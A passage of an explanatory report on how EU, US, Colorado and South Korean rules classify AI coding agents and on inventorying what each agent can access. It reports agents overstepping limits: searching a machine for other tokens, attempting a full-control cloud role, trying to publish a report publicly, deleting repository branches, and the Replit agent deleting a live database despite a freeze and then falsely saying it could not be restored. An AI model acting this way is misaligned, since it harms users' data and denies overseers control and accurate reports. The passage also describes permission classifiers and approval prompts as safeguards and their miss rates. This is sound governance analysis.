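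The defence works fairly well for B even without the vendor's help. From December 2027, the law covers the system, and the company is responsible for it and has to check it. The vendor's help would make that check better.

### Why the breaker software lies outside the AI Act

The breaker software could do the most damage, but the AI Act doesn't apply to it. The Act addresses the problems of systems that infer how to produce their outputs, such as behaviour that no engineer specified and that is hard to explain afterwards. An engineer can read the rule that opens a breaker and test it against known faults. Legislators left such software to other laws, even when it is dangerous.

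Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined. Coding agents weaken the reasoning behind this exclusion. If an agent wrote the rule for opening a breaker and an engineer only skimmed it, it's hard to say that people alone defined the rule. This probably doesn't make C an AI system, because the finished program still follows fixed rules and infers nothing. But the company may understand those rules less well than legislators expected.

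The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill this gap. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick summarises it, manufacturers place software on the market when they first supply it for distribution or use in a commercial context. The electricity company has not supplied C to anyone. If it licensed C to a neighbouring grid operator, the code could need a risk assessment, regular testing and years of support.

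Even then, the Act would address only part of the danger, because it concerns cybersecurity. A missing minus sign could keep a breaker closed during a fault without giving an attacker any way in, so the product could contain that error and still meet every security requirement.

### Liability and sector rules for the breaker software

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers some of the harm from such an error. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. Software counts as a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A passer-by injured by a faulty breaker routine could therefore have a claim against the electricity company.

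The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so a claim over older breaker software might depend on whether a later change was large enough to make it a new product. It covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so a factory that only loses a day's production in a blackout would need another legal basis for its claim.

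The injured person might also sue the agent's vendor, since the agent is software too. They would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The vendor would probably reply that it instructs customers to review and test the code. In either case, liability compensates people only after the harm. It gives the company a reason to test the breaker software but does not specify the tests.

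Sector rules apply earlier. NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in essential sectors, requires large electricity companies to manage security risks, including risks in how they develop and maintain their systems. Technical rules for grid equipment vary by country and may require tests of how a breaker behaves. Nannini and colleagues list NIS2 as a possible trigger for agents that run IT operations, but not for coding agents. That looks like an omission, because an agent that edits C helps develop and maintain an essential company's systems.

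For C, the company is clearly responsible, but the quality of the check depends largely on its own engineers. A careful grid operator would test every change on a simulated substation, but neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act would stop a careless one from relying only on the agent's own tests.

### One edit to the shared library

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to shrink the logs in D because storing them has become expensive. The agent removes a field that records the program version that wrote each entry. The tests pass, and a reviewer approves the change, which deletes only a few lines. A adopts the new version of the library that night, B a week later, and C at its next scheduled maintenance.

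In A, the missing field might only mean that an engineer takes longer to trace a bug. In B, it may break the law, because Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that people can trace what the system did. If a rejected applicant complains in the autumn, the company may be unable to tell which version of the ranker rejected them in March. In C, the Act requires no logs, but engineers investigating a blackout may not know whether the breaker was running the old code or the new code.

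The legal consequence of the edit depends on the program that adopts it. D's own legal status wouldn't warn anyone, because D is not an AI system, the company doesn't sell it, and logging is not a listed use. B's owners have to make sure that B still complies, but they may see only a new version of the logging library among updates to dozens of other components. The engineer who requested smaller logs may not know that B uses them.

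Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital that has four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that score to advise on the dose of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set how sensitive a ward alarm should be. The first system's vendor recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, following a plan declared in advance. This is probably not a substantial modification. But the other systems were validated on the old scores, so the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Schnurr considers it unclear how the Act should allocate responsibility for such effects.

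The electricity company owns all the affected software, so there is no dispute over which company is responsible. But the change there starts in a library that has no provider under the AI Act, whereas the hospital's vendors have a regulated system whose update they must assess.

### Buying the library instead of writing it

D would have more legal protection if the company had bought it. The supplier could be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, which would require it to test the library and report exploited vulnerabilities. Article 13 of that Act also requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build other firms' components into their products (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Because B is high-risk, the AI Act would also require a written agreement between the supplier and the company.

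Open-source libraries receive lighter treatment. Suppliers that publish tools and components under a free licence are exempt from the written agreement, unless they are publishing a general-purpose AI model. According to Orrick, the Cyber Resilience Act holds the people who publish an open-source project and control its releases responsible for it, not those who only contribute code. If the company's agent sends a faulty fix to a public library, the library's maintainers have to deal with it, as does any manufacturer that builds the library into a product.

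One way to protect D would be to give every shared component the highest status of any program that uses it. D would then count as high-risk because B uses it, and someone would have to consider the effect on applicants before removing a field from the logs. But the website team would also have to wait for that review before fixing the apostrophe bug. A large company has libraries that nearly all its programs use, and most of those libraries would end up in the top tier. The rule also wouldn't cover the risk to the breakers, because C isn't high-risk.

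### How many faults the checks have to catch

The defence also assumes that release checks can keep up with the agent. Agents drafted over 40% of new pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. That figure doesn't measure their share of the code in live use, because a pull request may contain one line or several thousand, some are never merged, and much of the code on GitHub isn't part of any live service. The share could be much higher or lower at a particular company.

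Barnett's comparison of agent and human changes provides more evidence about quality. Its odds ratio of 1.62 means that the number of changes needing a later fix, divided by the number that didn't, was 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. This is not the same as 62% more changes needing a fix. If 10% of human changes at the electricity company need a later fix, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.62 gives agents a rate of about 15%. Out of 300 agent pull requests in a day, about 46 would then need a fix, compared with 30 if people had written them.

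The 10% is an assumption, and the ratio comes from popular open-source projects, so it may differ for private grid software. The ratio is also not a vulnerability rate, since a later fix may have nothing to do with security.

These numbers partly support the defence. People write faulty code too, and under the law, their mistakes in C get the same weak checks. If breaker software needs more testing, legislators could require it for every change, whoever wrote it. That would probably be better than a rule for agents alone, since it would also catch human errors. But no such rule exists yet, and the agent is already adding changes faster than people could write them.

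Many small changes can also avoid a check that depends on the size of each one. If the agent adjusts one weight in B every night, each adjustment may be too small to count as a substantial modification, but after a year B could rank applicants very differently. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra work. Such reviews would help with B, but they would not apply to C or D, which have no assessment under the AI Act to compare with.

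### Code and commands that never become a product

Some of the agent's work never reaches a release check. An engineer may ask the agent for a script that moves old customer records to a new database, run it once and delete it. If the script mixes up two customers' addresses, the mistake remains in the database, but there is no finished program to classify.

The deployment pipeline is another internal tool with little regulation. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer's internal systems, including HR systems and deployment pipelines, do not count as remote data processing. They therefore do not become part of the regulated product on that ground. Yet an agent that can edit the pipeline's settings could switch off the security tests for the substation controller without changing the controller's own code. The manufacturer would still be responsible for the controller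 but would have lost the tests meant to catch its faults.

The agent can also cause harm without leaving any code to follow, for instance by running a command that deletes a live database. And it can do high-risk work without building a high-risk system. Suppose a manager at the electricity company asks it to prepare for the next day's interviews. The agent finds 400 CVs in a folder, writes a short script to rank them, gives the manager the top ten and deletes the script. The effect on the applicants is much the same as if the company had used B, but nobody has built, assessed or released a recruitment system.

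The company might have become a provider by changing the agent's purpose, but Schnurr argues that Article 25 is poorly suited to this situation. The article is written for cases where someone decides to use a system for a high-risk purpose, while here the agent chose to rank the applicants as one step in a broader task. A low threshold for what counts as a change of purpose would also turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers of high-risk systems.

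*Regulating AI Agents* traces difficulties like these to the Act's assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a defined role. The substation controller fits those assumptions because it has a manufacturer, a version number and a date of sale. The script that ranked the applicants had none of these and existed for only a few minutes, which leaves the agent that wrote it as the only AI system for the law to classify.

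## How consistently use-based rules sort coding tools in practice

The EU's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet check how vendors and inspectors classify coding agents under them. US federal agencies already label their own uses of AI every year and publish most of the results, including some for coding tools.

A use-based rule can fail because assessors in different offices give the same tool different tiers. It can also fail when assessors agree on a tier that is too low, because the rule doesn't require them to consider what the tool can access. The second failure is easy to mistake for success because the records look consistent.

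### Three definitions from outside the EU

Suppose the electricity company has three sister companies that use the same agent on the same four repositories. One belongs to the US government, like the Tennessee Valley Authority, another hires staff in Colorado, and the third supplies power in South Korea.

The US government's utility has to follow M-25-21, a memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. AGORA, a database of AI rules, dates it to 3 April 2025 (*Memo 25-21*, 2025). The memorandum attaches extra duties to "high-impact AI". *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* quotes the definition, under which the AI's output must serve as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" that have a significant, material or legally binding effect on rights or safety.

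Two careful people could disagree about how to classify an agent that writes the breaker software in C. The agent's code determines when a breaker opens, so its output seems to be the basis of an action that affects safety. But if an engineer reviews every change, the agent has only made a suggestion, and the engineer's approval is the basis. On that argument the permission mode matters, because no human approves the code when an agent merges its own changes. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule out this argument because they don't allow human approval to change a system's tier.

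The memorandum also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A code editor with a built-in assistant might qualify for this exclusion, but a separate agent that runs in a terminal probably would not, even if it used the same model.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which repeals the state's 2024 AI act and its "high-risk" category, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by xAI that was pending when the governor signed could delay it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) describes the new law's scope as technology that processes personal data used to "materially influence" a "consequential decision".

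Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) includes part of the definition of a consequential decision. That part covers an action "about a consumer" that relates to price, compensation or other material terms, if the action is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny the person's access to a covered domain. Housing is one such domain, but now only for buying or renting a home in Colorado. Employment was already on the 2024 list.

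The words "about a consumer" exclude the breaker software, because opening a breaker at the wrong moment can black out a district but is not a decision about any person. The law clearly covers the applicant-ranking system in B. It probably does not cover the agent that edits B, because that agent works on code and not on applicants' data, unless it tests its changes on real records.

Colorado's rule works better than the EU's when a manager has the agent rank 400 CVs itself. Colorado's law applies to decisions, so it doesn't matter that nobody built or released a recruitment system. The agent processed personal data and influenced who got an interview, which is probably enough for the law to apply.

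South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights and are used in listed areas, such as energy supply and hiring. The list ends with a catch-all for "other areas" that significantly affect the same interests, "as prescribed by Presidential Decree", in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

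Repositories B and C both belong to listed areas, but it is unclear whether an agent that writes software for the grid is itself used in energy supply. Unlike the EU's list, the Korean list doesn't require the AI to be a safety component, so an inspector could more easily argue that the agent is covered. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* found that the draft decree of September 2025 still left the definition unclear and left the science ministry to decide which systems qualify, based partly on how widely they are used. A ministry ruling on coding agents would give everyone in Korea the same answer, but until then each company has to guess whether its agents qualify.

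| What the agent does | M-25-21 | Colorado | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the website (A) | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Edits the applicant-ranking system (B) | Arguable | Probably not covered | Arguable |
| Edits the breaker software (C) | Arguable, depending on human review | Not covered | Arguable |
| Edits the shared library (D) | Probably not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
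| Ranks 400 CVs itself | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The three definitions give similar results for the website and the CVs. They differ or are inconclusive when the harm would come through code the agent leaves behind. All three were written for AI whose output goes directly into a decision, but a coding agent's output usually goes into another program.

### How US agencies list their coding tools

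Most federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gives them two ways to report. A specific use gets its own entry, with fields for its purpose, vendor, data and impact. But for 20 common uses of commercial products, an agency can report each type of use once for all its offices. These include "Generating code using AI", planning travel routes and unlocking phones by facial recognition.

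The agencies' lists are short. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists a coding assistant and several chatbots for generating code, with an estimated 1,001 to 5,000 users. It gives the same range for unlocking phones. The United States International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports one product, M365 Copilot, and 1 to 100 users. OSHRC, the small agency that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, answers "N" in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025).

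These rows have no impact label, but OMB's instructions imply one, because an agency must report any high-impact use individually, even if its type is on the common list. An agency that leaves its coding tools in the collective row therefore treats them as not high-impact. The Federal Reserve confirms this elsewhere in its inventory by stating that it has no uses affecting rights or safety.

Some agencies list coding tools separately in their AI inventories. The Department of Homeland Security's archived *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) has an entry called "Commercial Generative AI for Code Generation", for employees' day-to-day work. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's later inventory includes a coding assistant from the software company Palantir, which the immigration agency ICE uses to debug programs, query databases and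 analyse system metrics.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and property for the government, mentions code only as one purpose of its staff chatbot, whose website entry refers to "drafting functions and working code for engineers". The same page lists a toolkit, still in development, to help move old applications to new programming languages. An agency can therefore report AI-written code under a common use, a chatbot or a modernisation project.

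High-impact coding tools can't be counted from the published totals. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data, contains 3,611 individually reported uses, 445 of them high-impact. It places 394 uses under IT but doesn't separate coding tools from help-desk software, for example. Product names don't reliably identify coding tools either. Government Executive (2026) counts 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot, a name that covers both office assistants and coding tools.

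### How often assessors agree

In 2023, before the EU had settled the final text of the AI Act, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and found the remaining 40% unclear, so the true high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study came close to a direct test of reliability, which would compare the labels several assessors gave to the same system descriptions, but it measured only how often one team was in doubt. It also predates today's coding agents.

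Federal agencies labelled many of the same uses in their 2024 and 2025 inventories, so the labels can be compared over time. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name. Of those flagged as risky in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. Agencies flagged another 8 uses for the first time in 2025.

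If there were exactly 1,000 matched uses, 960 would have kept their status, which is 96% agreement. Much of that agreement comes from the roughly 785 uses that nobody flagged in either year. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each year's assessors used the label. Chance would give about 69% agreement, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

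This good result probably overstates how well independent assessors would agree, because the same agency labelled each use both times and could look up its earlier answer. But the definition also changed between the two years, which would have caused some of the disagreement. The Biden administration's rule covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas M-25-21 requires the AI to be a principal basis for the outcome. Agencies cited the new wording for more than half of the downgrades. The results also cover all types of AI, so they don't show how consistently agencies label coding tools.

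The rules look less consistent when agencies are compared with each other. In AI Analytics' figures, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) marked 215 of its 367 uses as high-impact, or 59%. The Department of Health and Human Services marked 2 of 447, which is under 1%. Their work differs, and the VA has more medical uses. But Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at Health and Human Services, so the two departments probably apply the definition differently.

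Similar tools can also get different labels within one department. ICE uses two generative AI tools from Palantir that extract information from text for law enforcement. One summarises tips from the public, and DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* labels it "Not high-impact". The other finds addresses in criminal records and warrants, and DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* labels it "Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". That label is for uses that M-25-21 treats as high-impact unless officials decide otherwise. Neither tool has to meet the extra requirements for high-impact uses, but only the second label shows that someone considered the presumption and rejected it.

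Across the government, 110 uses have this label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that "principal basis" is an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision because people often combine its output with other information. She thinks it would be easier to tell whether AI played any part in the decision.

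Friedler's version would produce more agreement about ICE's tools, but it would help less with a coding agent. The agent edits the ranking system in B weeks before an applicant is assessed, so it isn't part of the process that assesses them. Every assessor could apply the test literally and still leave the agent out.

Agencies that label their own tools also have an incentive to choose the tier that requires less work. They had until April 2026 to make their high-impact uses meet minimum safeguards or end them. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of these changes may be justified, but outside checks have been weak. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, found that Homeland Security didn't verify whether it had characterised each use correctly.

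### When everyone agrees on the low tier

The inventories show little sign of disagreement about coding tools. OMB put code generation on the list of common uses, so agencies only had to answer yes or no and name a product. They could all fill in the row the same way without considering whether the code was for a staff newsletter or an air traffic system.

This arrangement is defensible because thousands of employees use coding assistants, and a separate entry for each project would make the uses that affect benefits or arrests harder to find. If an agency builds an AI system with such an assistant, the finished system needs its own entry. FedScoop reports that ICE's résumé-screening tool, which scores job candidates with OpenAI's GPT-4, has an entry and is labelled high-impact. But the inventory covers only AI, so ordinary software that an agent writes for a dam or a power line gets no entry,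 just as the breaker software in C falls outside the EU AI Act.

M-25-21 could in principle do better than the EU's test. The EU classifies the product a vendor sells, while OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. The federal utility could therefore report "generating code for breaker control" individually as high-impact and leave its website work in the collective row. It would first need to know which repositories its agent can change. OMB's form has fields for the vendor, the training data and whether the use involves personal information, but none for what the AI can change or run. The closest is a question about whether the use has an Authorization to Operate, the security approval for running a system on a federal network.

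The VA is an example of how much one entry can hide. It is clearly willing to label tools high-impact, since it does so even for the chatbot on its public website. But Air Force Times reports that it lists GitHub Copilot alongside Grammarly among its tools for support tasks such as transcribing meetings, drafting documents and developing software.

kcoderva's *GitHub Copilot Enterprise Setup Guide*, an unofficial guide for VA staff, describes two ways to use that product. A new user starts with a chat page in the browser, which the guide calls limited. It then recommends installing Copilot in a code editor, where its agent mode can change files and folders directly and carry out automated tasks in several steps. Both come with the same subscription, so an employee who switches from one to the other gives the tool far more reach while the product's name and its listed purpose stay the same.

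## Listing what the agent can reach and change

The electricity company can keep its own record of what each installation of its coding agent can read, change, run or trigger, rather than settle for an inventory like the VA's. An installation is the agent running in one place with one set of permissions, so two engineers with the same subscription can have very different installations.

### What to record

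The company should get its answers from the systems that grant access, such as the repository host and the cloud account. Asking the agent is quicker, but agents can be wrong about what they are able to do. For each installation, someone should write down:

1. The repositories it can read. One access token often opens every repository in a company, including old ones with passwords in them.
2. The repositories it can write to, and every program that uses code from them.
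3. Whether it can merge. The repository host's settings show whether a person has to approve each pull request or whether another agent's approval is enough.
4. Whether merging triggers deployment, and whether the agent can edit the deployment pipeline.
5. The credentials available to it. These are the passwords, tokens and cloud accounts on the machine where it runs, including any that nobody intended it to use.
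6. The network addresses and outside tools it can use, such as a chat system, a ticket tracker or a live database.
7. The permission mode in force, and who or what approves the actions that need approval.
8. Which actions the company can undo, how long that takes and what it would lose in the meantime.

Credentials are probably the easiest item to get wrong. Claude Code can run any command its user could run, so on an engineer's laptop it may be able to use a database password the engineer saved two years ago. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the machine's settings for other access tokens, which could have been meant for a different task. A list of only the credentials someone deliberately gave the agent would omit those tokens.

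An agent may also be able to create new access. In a case from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a cloud role with full control of the account. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the electricity company lets its agent assign roles, the agent's reach includes everything those roles allow.

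Network access can turn a small failure into a leak. Another of Anthropic's agents could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked this too, but an installation without access to public sites could not have leaked the report that way even if the check had missed the attempt.

For the last item, the company should try restoring something. Engineers may assume they can recover a deleted database from last night's backup, then find that the backups stopped working in the spring. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote repository. Restoring the files on one engineer's laptop would not bring back the deleted branches.

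Once the company has the list, it can remove access that the agent doesn't need. *Aletheia* (2026) presents a way to test whether a given coding task needs the permissions that a repository's rules request for an agent. The company could do something similar by removing the agent's access to the customer database and having it repeat a few typical jobs, such as the apostrophe fix. If the agent still finishes them, it probably doesn't need the database. However, a few typical jobs won't reveal access that the agent needs only once a year.

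### One product with narrow or company-wide reach

Suppose the website team runs the agent on an isolated machine that the company deletes after each task. The same agent, with the same model and vendor instructions, also runs on the laptop of an engineer who maintains the shared library and the deployment pipeline.

| Item | Website team's installation | Library engineer's installation |
|---|---|---|
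| Repositories it can read | A | A, B, C and D |
| Repositories it can write to | A, which no other program uses | D, which A, B and C use |
| Can it merge? | No, an engineer must approve | Yes, in D, once the tests pass |
| Does merging trigger deployment? | Yes, to the live website | Yes, to A the same night; B and C adopt D later |
| Credentials | A temporary token for A | Everything on the laptop, including a password for the customer database |
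| Network and outside tools | A few approved download sites | The whole internet, the chat system and the pipeline's settings |
| Permission mode | Runs every command without approval | A classifier screens most actions |
| What the company can undo | Everything before the merge | Code changes, and database changes up to the last backup, but not sent messages or the effects of live code |

The library engineer's agent could do more harm than the website team's, even though it works under more supervision, so the permission mode alone would be misleading. The website team's agent never asks for approval, but about the worst it can do alone is ruin a machine that the company was going to delete anyway. It can also propose a bad change, but an engineer has to approve it. The library engineer's agent could delete customer records if the classifier misses one dangerous command.

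Each installation can write to only one of the four repositories. To see how the installations differ, the company has to look up which programs use each repository's code, then which programs use those, until it finds nothing new. The search from A ends immediately, while the search from D leads to the website, the applicant ranking and the breaker software. The library engineer's agent can therefore affect software across the company, even though it cannot write to repository C and has no connection to a substation.

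A use-based test would put both installations in the same tier. Listing what each agent can reach and change distinguishes them, although it doesn't determine how much reach is too much.

The list also goes out of date quickly. An engineer can connect the agent to a new database in a few minutes, and the vendor can change the default permission mode. The company probably has dozens of laptops with the agent on them, so it would need the repository host and cloud account to report changes in access automatically. A person would need to check the rest from time to time.

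### Written rules and enforced settings

Developers often keep instructions for coding agents in the repository, in files with names such as CLAUDE.md. These files are easy to check, but they aren't a reliable list of an agent's limits because the model may not follow them. To block an action reliably, someone has to set up a control that the product enforces.

In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often Claude Code offers such a control. A language model found 870 security rules in 481 public CLAUDE.md files and compared them with the product's documented controls. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample. About 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close the match had to be. Claude Code can enforce a rule against running a particular command, but it has no built-in way to enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because its controls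 can't check a commit for secrets.

The files came from GitHub's search results rather than a random sample, and the extraction method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in them. Yan also measured whether a control exists, not whether anyone had switched it on. Some developers will have left a useful control off, while others will have written their own checks. The electricity company's inventory should count a repository host setting that rejects changes to the breaker software as a limit on write access, but not a sentence in a file that forbids those changes.

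Few developers seem to declare permission limits in agent configuration files. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) studied 10,008 public repositories and found such limits in under 1% of these files, compared with 33% of the files that set up automated workflows on GitHub. Madatha calls this result indicative because the program that searched for the limits was fragile and found only 31 genuine cases. Madatha also works for a technology company and proposes a tool to manage agent configuration files.

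Madatha is more confident about copying. About 10% of the configuration files were exact duplicates of files in independent repositories, and in three-quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. A team may therefore be relying on rules written for another organisation's systems.

An agent may be tightly restricted even in a repository that declares no limits, because the limits can be set elsewhere. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the permission mode can come from an option the user types when starting the agent or from several settings files. A repository cannot switch its users into auto mode or the mode that bypasses approval. The VS Code extension checks the settings in a different order, so an engineer who opens the same repository in the terminal and in the editor may start in two different modes. The company therefore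 has to check which mode a session is running in.

Defaults vary between products, so "default settings" would be a poor entry in the inventory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, finds that OpenCode allows most actions inside a project by default. It asks before touching files elsewhere or reading files that typically hold passwords, and also when it gets stuck in a loop. Codex has the opposite default. A newer version of OpenCode's permission system also denies actions unless a rule allows them, so the entry would need the version number as well as the product's name.

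For some commercial products, the company may struggle to find out how approval works. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that gave them little information or control. Codex asked users for approval by default but also appeared to use an automatic reviewer. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. All five products are closed-source, so the researchers had to infer from each product's behavior how it enforced its rules.

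### How much freedom users give their agents

Users tend to loosen the permission mode as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so these users had chosen to change the setting.

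Experienced users still supervised Claude Code, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That can work well when an engineer watches the agent rewrite a web page, but it is less useful against a command that deletes a database in a few seconds.

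The same study covers agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are requests to run a command, edit a file or use a service. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures are estimates. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that Claude often labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The sample covers only one vendor's models. It also counts calls rather than agents, which gives coding a large weight because coding takes many calls. Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a test.

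Even a rate of 0.8% can mean many irreversible actions. If the electricity company's agent makes 100 tool calls for each of its 300 daily pull requests, it makes 30,000 calls a day, and 0.8% of those is 240. The company's own number could be much lower, because Anthropic's rate covers every type of agent and a coding agent on an isolated machine has few ways to do anything irreversible.

### Harm that a count of tool calls leaves out

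Counting irreversible tool calls also leaves out harm the agent's code does after someone merges it. When the agent removed the program version from the logs in repository D, it opened a file, deleted a few lines, ran the tests and opened a pull request. An engineer could reverse each step, so the count for the task would be zero. But restoring the deleted lines fixes only future log entries, not the ones B has already written without a version number.

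Anthropic acknowledges that it analysed customers' tool calls in isolation and could not see how they combined into longer sequences. Analysing whole sessions would help, but would still miss harm that occurs weeks later in a program the agent never opened. To count that harm, someone would have to find the fault in the live system, trace it to a change and establish that an agent wrote the change.

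Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar distinction between editing files and taking other actions. A classifier checks actions such as shell commands and web requests, and by default it is supposed to block the agent from deploying to production or pushing changes directly to the main version of the code. Anthropic says edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because people can review them later through version control, which tracks changes to the code.

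The classifier doesn't examine every edit, which is sensible because doing so would slow down routine work. But if the agent leaves out a minus sign while editing the breaker software, the classifier won't check for the mistake at that point. The company depends on tests and pull request review to catch it, so it needs to know who can merge as well as which permission mode is in force.

### Approval prompts and the August 2026 change of default

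Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first. The main reason for the change was approval fatigue, where people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed almost anything.

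Most of the actions are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, which suggests that they pay more attention when judging a whole plan than when judging one command at a time.

Anthropic tested whether people block dangerous commands, using 1,053 testers hired through a research company. During a coding session, each tester saw one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Approving the prompt did not run the command. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (about 14%), and the auto mode classifier blocked 937 (about 89%).

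Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have reduced the misses only from about 110 to 104 per 1,000. A person who saw only a few serious requests a day might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

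These numbers may not apply directly to the electricity company, for several reasons. Anthropic sells the classifier and commissioned the study. The testers worked in a prepared environment, not in their own codebases, so they had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who recognises the name of the live customer database might look more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes can look like a reasonable way to finish a task. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that other testing has also found automated permission systems missing some actions they should have stopped.

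Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary sessions, because the comparison included only flagged ones.

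The evidence probably shows that prompting an engineer about every command is a weak safeguard, but that doesn't mean a classifier is enough for the breakers. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The company may also have to correct its paperwork. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, said in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* that most governance documents still name a human approver where the AI now approves actions. If the electricity company's inventory lists an engineer as approving each command and the vendor then changes the default, the inventory may be wrong even though nobody at the company changed a setting.

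### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an app. The database held records on 1,206 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent needed only test data, but it could delete the real records because development and live use shared one database. SaaStr says its team had never realised the database was shared. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but the platform could not enforce a freeze. Like the rules in Yan's study, the instruction worked only if the model followed it.

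The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Replit now gives each published app its own production database, according to its documentation.

A use-based tier would not have revealed the danger. Building an app that stores business contacts is not a use listed in Annex III, so the agent would not be high-risk on the narrow reading of the EU's test. On the broad reading it could be, but so could the same agent on a project with no live data. The inventory would have revealed the danger if someone had checked which database the agent's credentials opened. A trial restore would also have shown that the agent was wrong about recovery.

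### The disputed Amazon outage

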